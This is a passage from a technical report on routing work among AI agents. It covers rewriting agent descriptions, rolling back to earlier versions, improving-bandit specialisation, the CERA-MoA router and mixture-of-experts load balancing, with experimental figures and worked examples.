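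Wang and colleagues' system keeps the records and writes new guidance for each task. It finds records of similar past tasks and either shows them to the agent or has a model turn them into advice, depending on how well each approach has worked before. It throws the advice away after the task, so $\eta$ is zero. Bad advice can still affect what the agent does and therefore what goes into the records.

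Across three benchmarks and three models, this method succeeded on 59.9% of tasks on average. Using records alone scored 53.5%, stored lessons 49.0% and both together 49.3%. A narrower comparison changed only whether the system kept its advice:

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
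| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice was better every time, although the gain for the stronger model on ALFWorld was small. Screening the lessons didn't remove the problem. In a separate WebShop test, GPT-5.5 had to approve each lesson before it was stored. This raised the score of a system that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved lessons to the method that writes fresh advice lowered that method's score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

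Generating fresh guidance would add proportionally more language model calls in a router than in these experiments. Agents in the experiments made about nine calls per task, so one more for advice made little difference, and the method averaged slightly fewer calls than using records alone (9.3 against 9.5). A router may make only one call per message. Writing new descriptions of all four agents in one extra call would double that, and using a separate call for each agent would raise it to five. The desk could write new descriptions only for messages where two agents look about equally suitable.

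### Rewriting from all the evidence

An option that takes less computation is to keep stored descriptions but write each new one from the whole success store, without showing the model the previous version. The old description then can't anchor the new one, and one unusual week can't dominate the text. For agent A, whose store grew to 540 successes, the 27 rewrites would require reading 7,560 past questions in total, roughly nine times as many as with FlyRoute's limit of 30 per rewrite. The desk could reduce this by rewriting less often, which may also improve results. In the puzzle experiments, updating the lessons after every 32 examples gave 59.0% accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 43.2% when GPT-5.4 updated them after every example.

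Large stores won't fit in one prompt, so the desk would have to take a sample. A plain random sample would be mostly common questions, so rare skills could drop out again. Sampling some successes from each kind of task would be safer. Zhang and colleagues found that summarising each type of task separately worked better than mixing them.

Starting afresh can't recover a condition that the evidence never contained, such as Email's limit to domains the company hosts. That condition has to come from the engineer's text or a record of failed attempts. But a model can draw false lessons from its failures. In one of the puzzle runs, GPT-5.4 also saw its failed attempts, and two of its five final lessons described a rule that didn't exist. Counting failures by type of task avoids this risk because the model doesn't have to explain them.

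Guo and colleagues suggest a way to protect unusual details. They left the expert's instructions unchanged, but marked the points that a model wouldn't have written by itself and told the agent to follow them closely. The pass rate rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, or about four tasks out of 87. At the desk, a similar comparison could produce a list of phrases that a rewrite may not remove without an engineer's approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, recommends accepting a rewrite only if it preserves the names, dates and identifiers that later searches will need.

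### Going back to a better version

Saving old versions lets the desk undo a bad rewrite, if it can tell the rewrite was bad. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves its best set of skills and returns to it if an update lowers performance. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rewritten skill overnight against the current one on the previous day's tasks, and adopts the new version only if it does better. *ScienceCUA* (2026) reports a more targeted check, in which the system merged two revisions of a skill and then repeated the two tasks that had led to them to make sure both still worked.

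Ma and colleagues argue that the skills in use can't get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements. That would be true if the tests were exact and covered everything. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true success rate from 80% to 75%, and the system tries each version on 20 separate tasks. The worse version will score higher more than a quarter of the time. Tests based on yesterday's tasks also can't detect the loss of a skill that nobody needed yesterday.

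The desk can run a larger test of the profiles with little extra work by reusing all four agents' stored answers to the same 1,000 past messages. The router chooses an agent for each message, first with the old descriptions and then with the new ones, and an engineer compares how many of the chosen agents' answers were right each time. The messages should include rare kinds of task, and people or scripts should grade the answers where possible.

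The best earlier version can go out of date. A description that did well in February doesn't mention the tool that Email gained in March, so restoring it would hide the tool again. The stored answers would also be out of date, so they would make the February description look right. So after any change to an agent, the desk needs new answers from it before comparing versions of its description.

### The missing test on profiles

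No published experiment seems to have followed routing descriptions through many rewrites and measured how each version affected the router's choices. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that make images and video, lists some that update their profiles of each tool from past results. It recommends checking whether such profiles remain accurate when tools, prices or requests change.

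FlyRoute comes closest to testing the effect of repeated rewriting. Its description of the Cloud Services agent would have been rewritten about 180 times if every training question for that agent had produced a success. After training, the router got 575 of the 610 Cloud Services test questions right with the learned descriptions and 576 without them. The rewriting had done no visible harm there, but the developers' original text and the past questions in the prompt could have made up for a bad description.

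A direct test would remove those supports. An engineer could save every version of each description, then have the router sort the same messages using only the first, fifth, tenth or thirtieth version. Comparing the results with those from descriptions written from scratch, based on the same successes, would show how much of any decline came from rewriting old text rather than from the evidence.

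## When agents also learn from the work they are given

So far, this report has assumed that routing changes what the system records about an agent but not what the agent can do. But many agents learn from their work. Some save notes on past cases and read them before the next task, and developers train others on the tasks they have handled. Routing then determines which agent gets practice, so an initially wrong profile can become accurate.

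### How a wrong profile becomes true

Suppose the support desk adds two identical agents, Shop 1 and Shop 2, for customers who run online shops. After handling $n$ payment problems, either agent has a success rate of

$$50\%+40\%\times\frac{n}{n+100} ,$$

so it starts at 50%, reaches 70% after 100 problems and approaches 90% in the long run.

A greedy router gives each of two agents one problem, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one succeeds. If only Shop 1 succeeds, it gets all the later problems. After 900 of them, Shop 1 solves 86% of problems and Shop 2 still solves about 50%, so the ranking is now correct, although it had no basis at first.

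An engineer might check by switching off learning and sending each agent 100 randomly chosen payment problems. Shop 1 would outperform Shop 2 by about 36 percentage points, with a standard error of six points. The test is fair, but it would have favoured Shop 2 just as strongly if the first two results had been reversed. Propensity weights can't help either, because the records no longer contain an error to correct.

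Concentrating the work can be the better choice. If the desk had split the 900 problems equally, each agent would now solve about 83%, slightly less than Shop 1 does. Researchers study this situation as the "improving bandits" problem, in which an agent's ability rises with the work it gets and each extra task adds no more than the one before. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* that the best plan in hindsight for this model gives every task to a single agent, though it is hard to know in advance which one.

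### Agents that start slowly

Patil and colleagues contrast an "early gifted" option with a "late bloomer". Suppose Shop 1 starts at 50% and can reach 70%, while Shop 2 starts at 40% and can reach 90%, and each gets halfway from its starting rate to its limit after 100 problems. With equal practice, Shop 2 pulls ahead after 50 problems each, but a router that chooses by current results alone will hardly ever use it.

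Once Shop 1 has had 900 problems and solves 68%, Shop 2 needs about 127 problems to match it. Twenty forced trials can reveal a large improvement in an agent of fixed ability, but they would only bring Shop 2 up to 48% and make it look like a failure. If the desk persisted for all 127, it would lose about 13 successes and gain about 130 over the next 1,000 problems.

The router can't make this calculation in advance because the agents' limits are unknown. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives a simple example with two options that improve at the same rate. Halfway through the run, one would stop improving and the other would continue. If the router has trained the one that stops, this becomes apparent only at the halfway point, when the other has too little time left to catch up. Every method therefore has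 some cases in which its losses grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Splitting tasks equally among agents can still lose most of the possible successes. Suppose only one of four agents can learn, and its success rate would climb steadily from 0% to 100% if it got every task. With a quarter of the tasks, it reaches only 25% and solves one-sixteenth as many tasks as it would have with all of them. Patil and colleagues prove that, with $k$ agents, an equal split can achieve as little as $2/k^2$ of the best possible total, or an eighth with four agents.

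One method keeps giving an agent work until it stops improving. Blum and Ravichandran's method picks an agent at random and keeps using it as long as its results stay above a threshold that rises steadily towards a target. If they fall below it, the method switches to another agent. Both methods have better worst-case guarantees than giving agents equal shares of the work, but they assume that the router can measure an agent's current ability exactly. A desk has only pass and fail results, so it would need batches of them to judge whether an agent is still improving. It could still borrow the idea of comparing a trainee with the level expected for its amount of practice, instead of with the experienced favourite.

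### Telling useful specialisation from the runaway kind

A test of current ability can't show whether specialisation has gone too far, because the agent given the most work improves with practice. The agents need to be compared with how they would have turned out if the work had been divided differently. An engineer can train a second copy of the system on the same tasks, divided equally among the agents, and compare the two copies in normal service, with the most-used agent removed, and on a different mix of tasks.

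Suppose the identical shop agents have handled 450 payment problems and 450 delivery problems between them, and practice on one kind doesn't help with the other.

| How the desk divided the work | Normal service | Shop 1 unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 took everything | 83% | 50% |
| Shop 1 took payments, Shop 2 took delivery | 83% | 66% |
| Each took half of each kind | 78% | 78% |

Dividing the work by subject is useful specialisation, because it beats equal shares by five points and leaves both agents good at something. Giving everything to Shop 1 works equally well until Shop 1 fails, leaving the desk with a spare agent that never learned the job. That may still be an acceptable risk, since Shop 1 would have to be unavailable for about 15% of the problems before equal shares gave better results overall.

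The comparison with an equally shared copy also matters when the mix of problems changes. If nine in ten of the practice problems had concerned payments, Shop 1 would solve 84% of the usual mix but only 71% if deliveries suddenly made up nine in ten. The drop wouldn't be due to the router overspecialising the agents, because the equally shared copy would also drop, from 80% to 64%. Both copies would do worse because they had seen few delivery problems in practice.

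Comparing two ways of routing tasks requires a full second training run. An agent's answers now depend on which tasks it has practised, so storing every agent's answers once and replaying them under the other routing no longer works.

### CERA-MoA, which trains the router and agents together

*CERA-MoA* (Jiang, He and Fang, 2026) describes a system that deliberately uses this loop. In the main experiments, four agents start from the same language model, such as Qwen3-4B, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. Reinforcement learning makes the agents more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. The router learns from the same rewards and sends each agent more of the kinds of query that agent handles well.

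The router gives each agent a familiarity score for each query. Two small networks per agent read the router's internal representation of the query. One keeps its random starting values and the other learns. If $d$ is the distance between their outputs, the familiarity is

$$f=e^{-2d} ,$$

which equals 1 when the outputs match and falls as they move apart. The fixed network contains no information about the agent's skill. It only provides a stationary point, and training moves the other network towards it after good results and away from it after bad ones.

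During training, the router ranks the agents by

$$f_i+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i+1}}+2\bar H_i ,$$

where $T$ is the number of queries so far, $n_i$ is the number of training examples agent $i$ has received and $\bar H_i$ measures how varied its outputs have been. The middle term is an exploration bonus of the upper-confidence kind. After 10,000 queries, it adds 0.60 for an agent with 100 examples and 0.07 for one with 8,000.

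The router then goes down the ranking and adds agents until their familiarities total at least 0.7, or uses all four if the total never gets that high. The bonuses don't count towards the 0.7, so if a bonus puts a neglected agent with a familiarity of 0.3 first in the ranking, the router still has to add at least one more agent and can compare them.

After each query, an agent's familiarity rises if its average reward was higher than the average across all participating agents, and otherwise falls. If two agents earn 0.6 and 0.4, their adjustments are weighted +0.1 and −0.1. When an agent works alone, there is no other agent to compare it with, so the system uses its whole reward as the weight. A lone agent that earns only 0.2 therefore gets a weight of +0.2, twice that of the agent that earned 0.6 in the pair.

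Any positive reward therefore raises a solo agent's familiarity, which makes the agent more likely to work alone again. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule so that familiarity would rise steadily, and they ran no experiments without it. A system could instead compare a solo agent's reward with the average reward on similar queries.

| Training method, Qwen3-4B | Average, nine familiar tests | Average, six new tests | Tokens per query |
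|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.6 | 53.0 | – |
| One agent trained by itself | 59.4 | 70.5 | – |
| AT-GRPO, the best baseline | 61.0 | 71.5 | – |
| CERA-MoA | 63.2 | 72.8 | 368 |
| CERA-MoA, three agents on every training query | 63.1 | 72.3 | 818 |
| CERA-MoA without exploration | 57.1 | 63.9 | 437 |

In the full system, which performed best, Agent 2 received most of the queries, and the others had smaller roles in coding, concise mathematics and logic, and general reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues removed both the exploration bonus and the term for varied outputs, one agent also dominated. Agent 3 received most of the queries, and two agents hardly took part. This version performed worst, and did worse than deliberately training a single agent.

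The version that trains three of the four agents on every query comes closest to a balanced comparison. It was almost exactly as accurate as the full system, which used less than half as many tokens per query. This suggests that letting the router concentrate the work mainly saved computation. The comparison is imperfect, however, because training three agents on every query may also give them more practice in total.

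All the results come from a single random seed. In another variant, the router required a total familiarity of 0.8 during training, which brought in more agents per query. Its best average on the familiar tests was 61.2, and Jiang and colleagues blame the extra agents for diluting specialisation. But always using three agents should have diluted it too, and that version scored 63.1. Gaps of about two points may therefore be partly luck, including CERA-MoA's lead over AT-GRPO, although CERA-MoA also led with two other base models and with a mixture of three. The six-point loss without exploration is more convincing because it is much larger than these gaps.

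Removing exploration lowered scores by nearly nine points on the new tests and by six on the familiar ones. One would expect this if a lopsided system copes less well with a change of tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't report what happens when Agent 2 is unavailable. An engineer could test this without retraining by blocking Agent 2 and sending its queries to the other three agents.

### The same loop inside a single model

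Designers of language models ran into this problem earlier, on a smaller scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gating network picks a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reported that the gating network tends to keep picking the same few experts. Those experts train faster, so the gating network picks them even more often.

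Their remedy was a balancing loss, an extra penalty that training tries to keep small. For each batch of text, they added up the weight the gating network gave to each expert and penalised

$$w\times\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the totals}}{\text{mean of the totals}}\right)^{2} ,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second loss evened out the number of examples each expert received.

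Without either loss, the busiest of 256 experts had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 39.8. With at least one loss, perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7. A balanced model with only 32 experts had a perplexity of 39.7, so the unbalanced model gained almost nothing from having eight times as many experts. A weak penalty was enough to prevent this. Making both losses 100 times stronger lowered the busiest expert's load from 1.37 to 1.07 times the average but left perplexity at 35.7.

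A balancing loss can also interfere with learning, because it changes the model's weights for reasons unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid this by adding a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the model picks experts. After each batch, the system updates the bias by

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i+0.001\times\operatorname{sign}(\text{average load}-\text{load}_i) .$$

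After each batch, an overloaded expert's bias falls by 0.001 and an underused one's rises by the same amount, so a gap of 0.01 between their scores closes after five batches. The bias affects which experts the model picks but not how much weight their outputs get. On a model with one billion parameters, this method cut the busiest expert's excess load from 72% to 4% and slightly improved perplexity, from 9.56 to 9.50. It may work less well at larger scales, since *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that imbalance under this kind of method rises sharply as the number of experts grows.

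### What forced balance costs

Results from newer experiments are more mixed on how much imbalance matters. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained models from scratch and switched the training text to code halfway through. Without balancing, 45% to 56% of the experts in their 64-expert models ended up with less than a quarter of a fair share of the work. Yet perplexity stayed within about 0.02 of that of the balanced models, whereas the gap was about four in Shazeer and colleagues' test.

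The unbalanced models had only one run per setting. A small model's average score also may not show the damage, since *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) found that small models' scores on ordinary training text did not track how well their experts had specialised.

Hou and Yurtsever also took a finished model, OLMoE, and trained it further on code. Their balancing method adjusts each bias in proportion to the imbalance instead of by a fixed step.

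| Method | Busiest expert's load, as a multiple of a fair share | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier text | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 55% |
| No balancing | 6.8 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Balancing loss | 5.4 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Bias, fixed steps | 2.0 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Bias, proportional steps | 1.9 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

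The model learned code equally well under all four methods, but it lost more of its earlier knowledge under the two that balanced the work best. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the bias sent code to experts specialised in other subjects and overwrote their knowledge. A desk could do similar damage by giving a share of the work on a new product to a learning agent that is the only one who understands an old product.

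The harm from enforcing balance also depends on how much text the system balances over. Falke and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Balancing within a single passage forces text in one language onto all the experts. When they balanced over 64 passages together, each expert could concentrate on one language and still get a fair share of the total. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over more passages also improved predictions, especially on specialised text such as mathematics, without making the experts' loads less even.

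By analogy, a desk that wants to spread practice should look at each agent's total work over a month rather than require equal shares of every kind of question. Even equal totals may be too strict, because customers' problems, unlike the eight languages, are not equally common. If only 5% of messages concern databases, the Databases agent shouldn't get a quarter of the work. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes uneven load as a natural by-product of specialisation. Equal shares can be a poor target even when they match the true division of work, as in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), where training with a penalty for uneven use sometimes recovered the correct experts less reliably.

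An even split of the total work can also depend on the current mix of tasks. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) describes models for text and images in which some experts are overloaded by text and others by images, so the two imbalances cancel out during training. Suppose one of two agents gets 80% of billing questions and 20% of technical ones. If there are equal numbers of each, it handles half of all questions, but if billing questions rise to 90% of the total, it handles 74%.

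A desk has less reason than a model designer to equalize loads. Designers often spread experts across many chips, so the busiest expert can delay the others. A desk mainly needs every agent to get enough practice to take over when necessary, and guaranteeing each one a small share of suitable work may be enough.
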